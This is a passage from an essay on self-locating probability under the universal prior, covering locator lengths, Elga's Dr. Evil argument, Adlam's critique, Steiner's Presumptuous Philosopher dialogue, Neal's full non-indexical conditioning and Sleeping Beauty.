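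Carlsmith admits that door numbers are a caricature of whatever the shortest locator would really use. He doesn't mention that the example is also misleading, because a universal machine can compute a number instead of reading it, and a very short program computes 10^6. Room 1,000,000, which Carlsmith dismisses as too unlikely to matter, should therefore get higher odds than most of its neighbours. Room 739,412 probably has no such short program.

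### Landmarks

The same reasoning gives higher odds to anyone in an easily described position, such as the end of a row. People who discuss UDASSA have suggested, sometimes as a joke, that you are more likely to be unusually tall or standing next to a very large sign.

One reader of Christiano's 2011 post asked whether living near a supermassive black hole would significantly raise the probability the prior assigns to you. Christiano answered that the theory predicts many such effects, but he doubted that such landmarks matter much, because specifying what a supermassive black hole is takes some work. A landmark that was very easy to specify would matter.

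A copy can be located by its coordinates or by its position relative to a landmark. Coordinates for a cubic metre take about 268 bits. Suppose it takes *D* bits to define a landmark and select it from any others of its kind, and another 20 bits to pick one of the million cubic metres nearest to it. The landmark then shortens the locator only if *D* is below about 248. If *D* is 100, a copy beside the landmark has a locator about 148 bits shorter than a copy in an unremarkable place, and is therefore about 4 × 10^44 times likelier. If *D* is 300, the landmark makes no difference. Nobody has worked out *D* for any real landmark.

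Much of this cancels when the copies are close together. A black hole near the building helps locate every room in it, so it doesn't affect the odds between rooms. Those odds depend on how many more bits the program needs to pick out each room once it has located the building.

### Elga's argument for equal odds

Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that you should assign equal odds to being each of the identical copies in one world. In his example, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when the Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message. They tell him that they have created an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base, and that they will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original,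 and so should surrender.

Elga's principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in states that they cannot tell apart. Without the restriction to one possible world, you would have to give the idea that you are a brain in a vat as much credence as the idea that you live an ordinary life, which Elga calls absurd.

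To defend the principle, he describes a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga then adds a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads. The researchers toss it during the night but duplicate Al however it lands, so the toss should make no difference to who Al thinks he is. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe on waking:

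1. His confidence in heads should be 10 percent, since he knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the toss.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it should stay at 10 percent, since the duplication happens either way.
3. If he learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, it should still stay at 10 percent.

By the second claim, tails-and-Al is nine times as likely as heads-and-Al, and by the third, so is tails-and-duplicate. The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, and since tails has 90 percent in total, each gets 45 percent. Heads-and-Al gets a ninth of that, 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for heads-and-duplicate. So Al should be 50 percent confident that he is Al. Elga extends this to larger groups of copies by considering what someone should believe given that he is one of two particular members.

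The argument depends most on the third claim, which Elga supports with another case. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Whoever wakes has exactly the information in the third claim. Elga argues that this person has learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to wake in this state however it landed. Remembering being Al is not evidence for heads, because the duplicate would have the same memories and reason in the same way, and Al knew the night before that whoever woke would have them.

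A person who uses the universal prior can accept the first two claims, but must reject the third if the two locators differ in length. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, work out what happens. Let *a* be the probability that Al gives to being Al when both people wake. In the coma case his probability for heads is then

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This equals 10 percent only if *a* is 1/2. If Al's locator is one bit shorter than the duplicate's, *a* is 2/3 and the probability of heads rises to 18 percent. If Al's locator is ten bits shorter, the probability rises to 99 percent.

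Azhar and colleagues conclude that Elga's argument is circular, because the third claim is true only for someone who already accepts equal odds. They still think equal odds are a reasonable default when there is no reason to favour either person, but they find no inconsistency in any other choice. Elga replied to them by email that the third claim could stand as an undefended premise, provided it appeals to people who are not already committed to indifference. Azhar and colleagues agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they do not find the premise appealing.

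*Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* (Marcoci, 2018) compares the argument to the mistake of a game-show contestant who sees the host open a losing door and thinks there is no reason to switch. *Should we respond to evil with indifference?* (Weatherson, 2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse uncertainty with risk. In a risky situation you have good grounds for a particular probability, as with a fair coin, but Al may have no such grounds for any probability.

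Elga's case makes unequal odds harder to defend. Al cannot detect anything that favours being Al, so a bias has to come from facts about his position that neither he nor the duplicate can observe. The universal prior allows such a bias because it assigns weights before anyone observes anything.

Elga admits that equal odds also have an awkward result. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, all in his present state and all facing torture if they surrender. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Under the universal prior, whether adding brains helps depends on the kind of locator. If programs find each brain by coordinates, every new brain adds weight to Dr. Evil's side. If they describe the brains in the base as a class and draw one at random, the class keeps the same total weight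 however many brains he installs, and each brain's share gets smaller.

### The case against any correct odds

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, rejects the assumption, shared by Elga and his rivals, that there are correct odds. She argues that you can rationally divide your confidence among copies in one world in any way that obeys the rules of probability.

Her argument applies to what she calls pure self-locating uncertainty, where all the candidates belong to the same possible world. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your uncertainty is only superficially about your location. You wake at different times in different possible worlds, and a biological process determines which of those worlds is actual, so evidence about that process can guide your odds. In the Dr. Evil case, no process puts you in one body rather than the other. A full list of the physical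 facts about both men leaves no further fact for the odds to be about.

She first considers whether practical success could be a reason to prefer particular odds. Suppose all the copies follow the same betting strategy, chosen to maximise the sum of *c*_i times the winnings of copy *i*, where *c*_i is how much they value that copy's winnings. The best probabilities for them to use are then the *c*_i, rescaled to add up to 1. Choosing the goal therefore determines the odds, with nothing left to investigate, whereas someone who wants to maximise her long-run winnings from bets on an ordinary coin still has to find out how often it lands heads.

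In Adlam's example, five copies are randomly assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and during a year-long coma each gets food in proportion to its number. When they wake, they must bet on their own number. If they value everyone's winnings equally, they should bet on 1, since two of them have it. If they weight each copy's winnings by its body mass, and the largest copy is heavy enough, they should bet on 10. Adlam thinks neither preference is irrational, so practical reason gives no grounds for choosing between the two sets of odds.

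Adlam then asks whether a principle of indifference could settle the matter without appealing to success. Such principles depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone drops a needle on a wooden floor, treating all angles as equally likely gives one probability that it crosses a crack. Treating all distances between its ends, measured at right angles to the cracks, as equally likely gives another. The right choice depends on how the person drops the needle. There is no corresponding process for copies, so she sees nothing that could determine whether to assign equal probability to each observer or to each kilogram of observer.

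Adlam also discusses a defence of indifference by the philosopher David Builes, who argues that the hypothesis that you are one person in a world cannot be simpler than the hypothesis that you are another. She goes further and claims that no reason of any kind could favour one over the other. The universal prior conflicts with both claims, because the length of a locator gives a definite sense in which one hypothesis is simpler. This does not refute Adlam, because the lengths depend on the machine, and she could ask why one machine's odds should be more binding than another's. Her standard would permit the prior's odds, but also odds proportional to body mass.

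Adlam's answer to Elga is more radical than that of Azhar and colleagues. When only one person wakes, the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, one with heads and one with tails, so the uncertainty is no longer pure. Adlam allows that there may then be a single correct probability for heads, but she denies that it has to match the conditional probability calculated from the case in which both people wake. She therefore gives up the usual rule that when you learn a condition, your new probabilities should equal your old ones conditional on it. Azhar and colleagues keep that rule and let the answer depend on *a*.

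Her view also permits a Joe to be nearly certain, for no reason, that he is in room 739,412. She can call this unnatural, since she accepts that equal odds may be how people like us naturally reason, but not irrational. Many readers will find that hard to accept, though it is difficult to say which fact about the world this Joe has ignored.

### Why the choice of machine matters so much

Changing only the notation in the table of room codes raises the probability of room 1 from one in a million to more than a half. The invariance theorem limits such changes only loosely. If a change of machine can alter a locator's length by up to *c* bits, it can lengthen one copy's locator and shorten another's, changing the odds between them by a factor of up to 2^(2*c*). With *c* = 100, this factor is about 10^60.

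You can easily construct a universal machine that favours any copy you like. Given a universal machine U, you can build a second machine, V, that reads one extra bit at the start of each locator. If the bit is 1, V handles the rest as U would. If it is 0, V stops reading and picks the Joe in room 739,412. V is still universal, but this Joe has at least half of the total probability. V is not very exotic either, since U can imitate it with a short program that contains little more than the room number, which takes about 20 bits.

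Someone could rig a machine for ordinary prediction in the same way, by giving half of the weight to a program that prints 010101 forever, but the first digit out of place would eliminate that program. With a rigged locator, no observation can reduce the bias while the copies see the same things. The bias remains until the observer opens the door and reads the number, which answers the question.

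This also weakens the usual reason for trusting short programs. Scientists prefer simple theories partly because simple theories have predicted well where more complicated ones failed. Two locators that print the same string have never been compared in this way, so that record doesn't support favouring the shorter one.

A history of being copied would make the odds more even for most copies. Suppose researchers have put Joe through the same experiment fifty times and shown him his room number after each waking. Most of the resulting Joes remember fifty numbers with no pattern. A program that writes those numbers in gamma code needs over 800 bits more than one that uses twenty bits per room number, so it has lost almost all of its weight. On the next waking, these Joes should give nearly equal odds to every room, unless their machine's bias is worth hundreds of bits. Carlsmith doubts that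 he would walk out and find himself in room 1 three times out of four. After enough wakings, Solomonoff induction would no longer predict this either, but on the first waking it has no such record to use.

### Can the odds be brought closer to even?

Defenders of the universal prior can reply that realistic locators differ much less than room numbers do. Carlsmith doubts this, because every extra bit greatly lowers a copy's odds and it takes many bits to tell many copies apart. But long locators can be equal in length, as the twenty-digit code shows. Only about one room in a thousand can have a locator of ten bits or fewer, and no room needs many more than twenty, because a program can always use the room's twenty digits and a short routine for reading them. Most pairs of rooms therefore have fairly similar odds.

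The reply works for copies in unremarkable places but fails for any copy with a very short description, such as the one in room 1. If the routines for reading the gamma code and the twenty-digit code are equally long, adding the weights from both codes gives two typical rooms with high numbers almost exactly even odds. But room 1 still gets about a quarter of the total probability, which makes it about 524,000 times likelier than a typical room.

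One can also argue for equal odds from ignorance. Carlsmith describes ten identical people in a row of rooms numbered with the first ten primes. The rooms also have hats, which get larger from the other end of the row, and singing pigeons sit on every second hat. The shortest locator might use the primes, the hats, the pigeons or something nobody has thought of. Someone who has no idea which people it favours can reason that each person gets a tenth on average across all the possible locators.

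Ignorance about the locator justifies equal odds if it treats everyone alike. For the million Joes it probably doesn't, since most ways of writing numbers favour 1 over 739,412. If you give only a 10 percent chance to Carlsmith's locator and 90 percent to one that treats all rooms alike, room 1 still gets about one chance in thirty. When ignorance does justify equal odds, those odds come from a principle of indifference about locators, which is close to the principle that the universal prior was supposed to replace. Carlsmith also objects that this kind of guessing doesn't simplify the ideal calculation, as a rough Bayesian estimate of what a medical test shows does.

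Some inequality is unavoidable if there may be infinitely many copies, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity, not one. Carlsmith considers the ability to handle such cases the strongest reason to tolerate unequal odds, and thinks it would be ad hoc to use equal odds only for finite populations. Adlam concludes instead that equal odds have more intuitive appeal when the number of copies is finite, but are no more rationally binding.

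The argument from infinity requires the probabilities to fall off somewhere along an endless row of rooms, but it doesn't determine where. One could divide half of the total probability equally among the first million rooms and spread the other half over the rest. Any two of the first million rooms, such as room 1 and room 10, would then have even odds in an infinite world.

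## Odds between worlds with different numbers of copies

Suppose a world program has *w* bits and generates a world with *N* copies of you, whose locators have *l*_1, *l*_2, …, *l*_N bits. Each copy contributes one program that prints your data, and all of these programs contain the same factor 2^(−*w*). Together they give

total weight of the world = 2^(−*w*) × (2^(−*l*_1) + 2^(−*l*_2) + … + 2^(−*l*_N)).

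The locator sum, *S*, is the part in brackets. If two worlds have equally long programs, the odds between them are the ratio of their locator sums.

For example, one world has a single copy with a 12-bit locator, and another has three copies with locators of 12, 13 and 14 bits. The three copies together have 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 times the weight of the single copy, so the probability that you are in the world with three copies is about 64 percent. Under SIA it is 75 percent, and under SSA, with only the copies in the reference class, it is 50 percent.

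The lengths of the world programs still matter. If one world has a million copies, its rival has one, and all the locators are equally long, the first world loses its entire advantage from having more copies once its program is 20 bits longer than its rival's.

### Four rules for the length of a locator

From here on, we compare two worlds with equally long programs, one with a single copy and the other with *N* copies. The gain is the locator sum of the *N*-copy world divided by that of the single-copy world. It depends on how a copy's locator length changes with the number of copies, and people have proposed or assumed at least four rules for this change.

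Under the **equal-length** rule, every copy's locator is as long as the lone copy's. In Carlsmith's example, there is one Joe in room 0 on heads, and one Joe in each of rooms 0 and 1 on tails. Each room number has one digit, so the three programs are equally long and heads gets probability 1/3. In general, having *N* copies multiplies a world's odds by *N* relative to a world with one copy, which is the same result as SIA.

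Under the **fixed-index** rule, the program describes the copies as a class and then picks one with an index of log2 *N* bits. A lone copy needs no index. Each of the *N* copies has 1/*N* of the lone copy's weight, so the gain is 1, as on SSA. (An index of whole bits does slightly worse. Ten copies need four bits each, which gives a gain of 10/16 unless the program puts the six spare codewords to use.)

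Under the **1/*n*** rule, picking out copy number *n* takes log2 *n* bits, about the length of *n* in binary, so that copy has 1/*n* of the lone copy's weight. Together, *N* copies have 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N* times the lone copy's weight, a gain that grows like the natural logarithm of *N*.

The last rule uses the **Elias gamma code** for the copy's number. Copy 1 takes one bit, copies 2 and 3 take three bits each, copies 4 to 7 take five bits each, and so on. The groups after copy 1 add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of copy 1's weight, so the gain approaches 2 but never reaches it.

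| Rule | Weight of copy *n* relative to a lone copy | Gain for 10 copies | Gain for a million | Gain for a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 1 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Fixed index | 1/*N* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 2.9 | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| Elias gamma code | 1, then 1/4 twice, then 1/16 four times, … | 1.8 | just under 2 | just under 2 |

The 1/*n* weights are not a prior, because their sum grows without bound as *N* increases. So no prefix-free code can have the corresponding lengths, even if the weights are scaled down by a constant. For Sleeping Beauty's two wakings, the rules give heads probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 4/9, in the order of the table.

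### Steiner's engineer and the Presumptuous Philosopher

In 2020, Charlie Steiner posted a dialogue on the forum LessWrong that applies this kind of reasoning to the Presumptuous Philosopher. The philosopher has told the physicists that T2 is a trillion times likelier than T1. An engineer who uses Solomonoff induction asks why the number of observers should matter to someone who only wants a short way to predict their own data. The philosopher replies that a theory is a collection of hypotheses, one for each copy of you, and that each should get its share of the probability.

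The engineer accepts this but thinks the shares are unequal, because 10^10 takes more bits to write than 1. If the number *n* takes log2 *n* bits, person *n* has weight 1/*n*, and a theory's total weight grows only with the logarithm of its population.

The philosopher then asks what happens when both populations grow by the same factor. With one copy in T1 and a trillion in T2, the engineer's odds are about 28 to 1. If each theory has ten times as many copies, the odds fall, although T2 still has a trillion times as many as T1. With a trillion copies in T1 and a trillion trillion in T2, the odds are only about 2 to 1. Steiner left open whether to modify Solomonoff induction or to stop expecting the odds to stay the same when both populations grow by the same factor.

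Some of his figures are rough. For ten copies against ten trillion, he gives 8 to 1, but his own formula, (28 + ln 10)/(1 + ln 10), comes to about 9.2, and summing the weights exactly gives 10.4.

| Copies in T1 and in T2 | Steiner's odds for T2 | Exact odds with 1/*n* weights | Odds with gamma code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and a trillion | 28 | 28.2 | 2.0 |
| 10 and 10 trillion | 8 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
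| A trillion and a trillion trillion | 2 | 1.98 | 1 + 10^(−12) |

It makes little difference that Bostrom's observers are not exact copies of one another. Suppose each has the same tiny chance ε of having exactly your data, and the program uses further input bits to determine random events. Then the inputs that give a person your data make up a fraction ε of that person's weight. Every term in both locator sums is multiplied by ε, which cancels in the odds.

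Commenters on the dialogue found that the real mistake is the 1/*n* rule itself. One pointed out that the rule ignores the bits needed to mark where a number ends, and proposed a fixed-length index instead, with 40 bits for each of the trillion copies in T2 and none for the single copy in T1, so that the number of copies cancels out exactly. The same commenter objected that the engineer's rule favours person 1 over person 10^10 even though we could have numbered everybody in a different order.

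Another commenter kept the unequal weights but replaced the 1/*n* rule with prefix-free complexity. The weights then have a finite sum, so extra copies can raise a theory's odds by at most a constant factor. A third estimated that a typical number takes around log2 *n* + log2 log2 *n* bits, including the bits needed to state its length. This is close, but taken literally it gives weights of 1/(*n* log2 *n*), whose sum is still infinite, though it grows extremely slowly. The Elias delta code uses about twice as many bits for the length, and its weights do have a finite sum. With this code, a million copies raise a theory's odds by a factor of 1.89, and a trillion copies raise them by a factor of 1.95.

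Steiner's sequel, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, sides with the philosopher but keeps the claim that Solomonoff induction makes a world with a trillion times as many copies only a few times as likely. Several people took the exchange to mean that Solomonoff induction agrees with SSA, but *Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* disputes this. I think the engineer's conclusion follows if the shortest programs find people by numbering them, but nobody in the dialogue gives a reason to think that they do.

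### How much extra copies can add

The Kraft inequality limits the gain whatever the code, because it keeps the locator sum at or below 1 however many copies the world contains. If a lone copy's locator has *l* bits, the locator sum of the single-copy world is 2^(−*l*). Therefore

gain ≤ 1 / 2^(−*l*) = 2^*l*.

If all the locators begin with the same *c*-bit instruction, such as one for reading observations out of a brain, the parts after it also form a prefix-free code. The bound then tightens to 2^(*l* − *c*), so only the bits that differ between copies count. In gamma code the lone copy's number takes one bit, so the gain stays below 2.

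This bound does not rule out the philosopher's reasoning. A gain of a trillion needs an address of only 40 bits, and specifying one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe takes roughly 330 bits. With addresses that long, the bound allows a gain of up to about 10^99.

The universal prior keeps the total finite when there are infinitely many possible worlds, but SIA does not. Consider worlds with 10^*m* copies, one for each whole number *m*. A program can specify *m* in gamma code, so the prior for such a world falls only about as fast as 1/*m*². SIA multiplies that prior by 10^*m*, so the products grow without limit and no rescaling makes them add up to 1. If the locators have prefix-free codes, each world's prior is multiplied by at most 1, so the total stays finite.

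A commenter on Steiner's dialogue suggested another limit: a world with *n* people takes at least K(*n*) bits to describe, so very large populations must eventually become improbable. Somebody objected that a program can generate *n* people without ever stating the number. The response was that if a fixed routine can count the people in a world, the world program plus the routine is itself a program for *n*, so the world program can't be much shorter than K(*n*). That is correct, but it helps little against T2, because a trillion trillion trillion is a round number with a very short program.

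In practice, another relation between the quantities is more informative. Suppose that adding copies leaves the original copy's locator unchanged, and let *q* be your probability of being the original, given that you are in the crowded world. This is the original's weight divided by the locator sum, 2^(−*l*)/*S*. The gain is *S*/2^(−*l*), so

gain = 1/*q*.

If all *N* copies have equal odds, *q* is 1/*N* and the gain is *N*. If the gain is only 2, the original has half the probability, as room 1 does in gamma code. Carlsmith argued, without giving a formula, that the more evenly the prior divides probability among copies, the more room it leaves for the presumptuousness that its defenders hoped to avoid.

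A fixed index avoids the tension by lengthening the original's locator when there are more copies, but then the other copies affect your beliefs even after you learn that you are the original. That discovery favours the single-copy world by *N* to 1, which is how Quantum Joe became nearly certain of his random digit. Under any rule that keeps the original's locator the same length, the odds at that point are even. So no rule can combine equal odds among copies, a small gain, and indifference to the other copies once you know which one you are. Barlow's theorem forces much the same choice without referring to programs.

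### Copies per address

Which rule applies depends on what the locators point to. Suppose a world has *A* places, the program gives every place an address of log2 *A* bits, and copies occupy *k* of the places. Apart from the shared instruction, each copy has weight 1/*A*, so the locator sum is

*S* = *k*/*A*.

This is the share of the address space that copies fill. It has the same form as SSA's factor *k*/*n*, except that *A* counts all addresses, including those with no observer.

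If a region of 2^30 cells, about a billion, contains eight copies, each address has 30 bits and the locator sum is 8 × 2^(−30) = 2^(−27). If the same region contains 8,192 copies, each address still has 30 bits, so the sum rises to 2^13 × 2^(−30) = 2^(−17). Multiplying the number of copies by 1,024 therefore multiplies the sum by 1,024, exactly the same factor as under SIA.

If the region instead grows to 2^40 cells and the copies stay as dense as they were at the start, there are again 8,192 of them, but each address now has 40 bits. The sum is 2^13 × 2^(−40) = 2^(−27), the same as at the start, so the gain is 1. Several commenters on Steiner's dialogue made this point. One described the locator as the position of a camera and noted that three more bits can specify positions throughout eight times the volume, which contains eight times as many observers.

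If the region grows and no copies are added, the sum falls to 8 × 2^(−40) = 2^(−37), so the extra empty space alone reduces the world's weight by a factor of 1,024. Neither SIA nor SSA has this consequence. A program could avoid most of the loss by numbering the cells outward from some origin, so that copies near it keep their short addresses. But unless something already singles out that origin, the program needs extra bits to specify it.

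Bostrom and Ćirković told two stories about the Presumptuous Philosopher and thought that both counted against SIA. Coordinate locators give different odds in the two stories. In the original, the theories differ in the size of the universe. If observers are equally dense under both theories, T2 has a trillion times as many, but their addresses are about 40 bits longer, which cancels the advantage and leaves the odds even. In the sequel, only the density of observers differs, so the theory with more observers gains a factor of a trillion, and the philosopher is right to keep betting on it after the experiment goes against him.

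The universal prior makes Olum's suggestion, that a theory's prior might fall as its universe gets larger, look less arbitrary. A huge universe can have a very short world program, so the universal prior does not penalise matter or space as such, but it takes extra bits to specify where you are in a larger universe.

If a program instead searches for observers of some type and picks one from the list, its address space is that list. *A* is then the number of observers who fit the description, so the result matches SSA's. In Bostrom's black-bearded man example, if the program searches for people, the answer depends, as on SSA, on whether the second room holds a man or a rock if the coin lands tails. Heads gets 1/2 in both cases if the program uses coordinates in a space that is the same size however the coin lands, because a rock takes up an address just as a man does.

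One commenter thought that the philosopher's argument fails under both kinds of locator. The commenter's reasons were that different physical theories should not change how common people like you are among observers of your type, and that they could hardly change the density of copies, because we would notice any copies nearby. The claim about density is doubtful, because exact copies could be too distant to see and still be much denser on one theory than on another. Astronomers have also proposed theories that fit what we see but disagree about how many planets could support life.

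### Asking only whether someone like you exists

The statistician Neal (2006) proposed a method that needs neither locators nor reference classes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. You condition on the fact that somebody exists with all your memories, including those that seem irrelevant. You ignore the fact that this somebody is you, which philosophers call indexical information.

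Neal illustrates the method with an experiment that has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely beforehand. Every subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room, and you record heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on somebody having recorded that sequence, the probability that there is one subject is 0.9 percent and the probability that there are twenty is 6.9 percent. But you also know that a subject who recorded it has your hair colour, your taste in music and your other traits. Any given subject is so unlikely to match all of this that each extra subject adds almost the same chance of a match. The probabilities therefore become 1/210 for one subject and 20/210 for twenty, the same as under SIA.

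In general, if each of *n* observers independently has a chance ε of having your memories, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − ε)^*n*.

When *n*ε is small, this chance is close to *n*ε, so Neal's method agrees with SIA. Once somebody like you almost certainly exists, the chance levels off at 1, and further observers make no difference. The universal prior with equal-length locators doesn't level off this way, because every additional copy contributes another program until no addresses are left.

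The two approaches therefore disagree about exact copies. In the coin-tossing machine, somebody with your memories exists however the coin lands, so Neal's method gives heads 1/2. If each room also has a picture chosen at random from *K* pictures, the probability of heads once you have seen yours is 1/(3 − 1/*K*), which is 2/5 for two pictures and close to 1/3 for a hundred. With equal-length locators, the universal prior gives 1/3 with or without pictures. It seems a defect in Neal's method that you can know before you look that your confidence in heads will drop, whichever picture you see.

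Neal would answer that assuming exact copies is far-fetched and a poor guide to ordinary reasoning. He estimates that human brains can hold about 10^30,000,000,000 different sets of memories, while the observable universe has room for at most 10^42 observers over its history. A second person with your memories becomes likely only if the universe is about 10^29,999,999,958 times larger than the part we can see. His method fails if the universe is infinite, because somebody then has your memories under every theory. He proposes to ignore that problem for now.

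He also thinks density and size should be treated differently. His example for density is the astronomer L. S. Marochnik's theory that Earth-like planets form only in a narrow zone of the galaxy. Suppose the zone contains one star in sixteen, and a rival theory allows such planets everywhere. Before you know where the Sun is, Neal's method favours the rival by 16 to 1. If you then find that the Sun lies in the zone, the odds return to even. On SSA the odds start even, and the discovery shifts them to 16 to 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory. Coordinate locators give the same odds as Neal's method at both steps, because the galaxy has the same number of addresses on either theory, and the discovery rules out fifteen sixteenths of the people who would exist on the rival theory.

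To test these answers, Neal imagines intelligent beings who live in the atmosphere of every star, and so exist however common planets are. Those in our Sun would count our existence as evidence that planets are everywhere, but would stop doing so if they learned that the Sun is in the special zone. Similarly, finding a fish in a lake you already know is acidic doesn't tell you whether it lives only in acidic lakes. It would be odd for us to disagree with the Sun's inhabitants after sharing all our data. People who use SSA can also reach agreement, but only if both sides put planet-dwellers and star-dwellers in a single reference class, and then their conclusions depend on how many star-dwellers there are.

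The same reasoning can produce alarming confidence. In another of Neal's examples, you use Newton's theory of gravity to calculate that the galaxy has a thousand Earth-like planets, then repeat the calculation with Einstein's and get a billion. Because you may have made a mistake, you consider the two figures equally likely. Neal's method multiplies the odds of the higher figure by a million before you have checked your arithmetic, and coordinate locators do the same. His partial answer is that a crowded galaxy would probably have brought us visitors or signals. Their absence limits how dense observers can be, and so how much a theory's odds can rise because it predicts more of them.

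Neal finds no imaginary companions who could settle how to compare theories that differ in size. He considers a torus-shaped universe and a spherical one with a trillionth of its volume. His method favours the torus by a trillion to one if the priors are equal, but he sees no good basis for any prior about the shape of space. Anyone who prefers the sphere could also remove its disadvantage by supposing that there are a trillion separate spherical universes. The universal prior does give an answer, at least when observers are located by coordinates. A position in the torus takes 40 more bits to specify than a position in the single sphere. A position among a trillion spheres also takes 40 more, because the program must specify which sphere. These extra bits cancel the advantage of having more copies, so the odds between the three theories depend only on the lengths of their world programs.

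### Ten decorated rooms or ninety

All of these results assume that we know what kind of locator is shortest. Carlsmith's coin toss is meant to show that we rarely do. If the coin lands heads, God makes the row of ten rooms with the primes, hats and pigeons, and puts one of ten identical people in each. If it lands tails, he makes ninety people in similar rooms, and gives the pigeons double-thick neurons made of gold. If you wake in one of the rooms, how likely is it that the coin landed heads?

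SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10, since tails has nine times as many people. SSA gives 1/2, as long as God is not in the reference class. Neither depends on the decorations. Under the universal prior, any of the decorations might matter, as might the lengths of the two world programs. However, a program that describes the whole procedure and takes the coin toss from one random input bit would treat heads and tails alike.

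| What the shortest locator uses | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Coordinates in a space of fixed size | 10% |
| A random draw from the people in the rooms | 50% |
| The position in the row, in gamma code | 48% |
| The prime number on the door, in gamma code | 49% |
| The largest hat | 50% |

The last row assumes that in each world only the person with the largest hat has a short locator, so that person gets nearly all of the world's weight.

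Carlsmith's own guess varies between 1/10 and 1/2, depending on how many locators of each kind he imagines, but the answer could lie outside that range. Gold neurons exist only on tails, and they might make a convenient landmark. If they make the locators of people in the ninety rooms ten bits shorter than those of people in the ten rooms, the odds for tails are 9 × 1,024 to 1, and the probability of heads is about 1 in 9,000.

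## Sleeping Beauty, and updating as copies are made and destroyed

In the Sleeping Beauty experiment, the probability of heads depends on the rule for locators. If the programs for the heads and tails worlds are equally long, the probability is 1/3 when locators find wakings by date, 1/2 when they draw one of her wakings at random, and 4/9 when they number the wakings in gamma code.

But a program might skip the number when there is only one waking. The heads waking then has weight 1, against 1/2 + 1/8 for the two tails wakings, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 5/8) = 8/13, or about 62 percent. This is higher than the halfer's answer because the code assigns 3/8 of the weight on tails to later wakings that never happen.

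| How the locator finds a waking | Heads, on waking | Monday, if tails | Heads, once she learns it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date, all dates equally long | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| By a random draw from her wakings | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| By a gamma-coded number in both worlds | 4/9 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| By a gamma-coded number on tails only | 8/13 | 4/5 | 2/3 |

Elga's argument that heads has probability 1/3 requires Monday and Tuesday to be equally likely given tails, and heads to have probability 1/2 once Beauty learns that it is Monday. Of these locators, only dates of equal length satisfy both requirements.

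### Counting every description of a waking

The LessWrong post that disputes the link between Solomonoff induction and SSA uses a different way of counting. (Heads and tails are swapped here because the post uses them the other way round.) The post first gives the case for 1/2, which is that heads-and-Monday takes one bit less to describe than tails-and-Monday, because anyone who knows the coin landed heads already knows the day.

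The post replies that tails-and-Tuesday is just as short, because "Tuesday" already implies tails. Tails-and-Monday needs two bits, but it can be written as either "tails, then Monday" or "Monday, then tails". Together, these two two-bit descriptions have the same weight as a single one-bit description. All three situations therefore get equal weight, which gives heads a probability of 1/3.

This count misses some descriptions. Heads-and-Monday can also be written "Monday, then heads", and tails-and-Tuesday can be written "tails, then Tuesday". With these included, the weights are 1/2 + 1/4 for heads-and-Monday, 1/2 + 1/4 for tails-and-Tuesday, and 1/4 + 1/4 for tails-and-Monday. Heads then gets 3/8, and on tails Tuesday is likelier than Monday by 3 to 2. (A program also needs a bit to state whether the coin or the day comes first, but this halves every weight and leaves the odds alone.)

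The post suggests, without proof, that the same thing may happen with any number of observers. The second observer is also "the one after the first" and "the one before the third", and perhaps all these descriptions add up to full SIA. The coding theorem rules this out for an infinite list of observers, because extra descriptions can raise anyone's weight by at most a fixed factor. In gamma code, the first observer starts with about 275 billion times the weight of the millionth, and the gap keeps growing further down the list, so no fixed factor can close it. The locator weights of all the copies also add up to at most 1, which limits the gain from extra copies. Up to that limit, coordinates of equal length already give SIA's answer without extra descriptions.

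The post also gives a thought experiment meant to make the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion feel natural. Suppose that a minute ago there were a trillion trillion trillion observers. Omega, the all-powerful experimenter in many such puzzles, then pressed a button that tossed a fair coin and, on heads, killed all but a trillion of them at random. You are alive. Your chance of surviving heads was 10^(−24), so you should be almost certain the coin landed tails.

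That answer is right, but someone who uses SSA can accept it too if they include the dead in the reference class. Everybody in the story exists before the toss, so surviving it is ordinary evidence. In the Presumptuous Philosopher's case, the smaller universe never contained the extra people. The two cases are alike only if you could have been one of the people who would not have existed, which is roughly what SIA assumes.

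### Where the wider dispute stands

Most of the literature on Sleeping Beauty doesn't mention programs. Barlow proves that thirders must reject the Principal Principle and halfers must reject equivalent information. For experiments that run day by day, Barlow also proves that equivalent information amounts to a rule about future chance events. If Beauty learns what day it is, she and an outsider who knows she is awake must assign those events the same probabilities.

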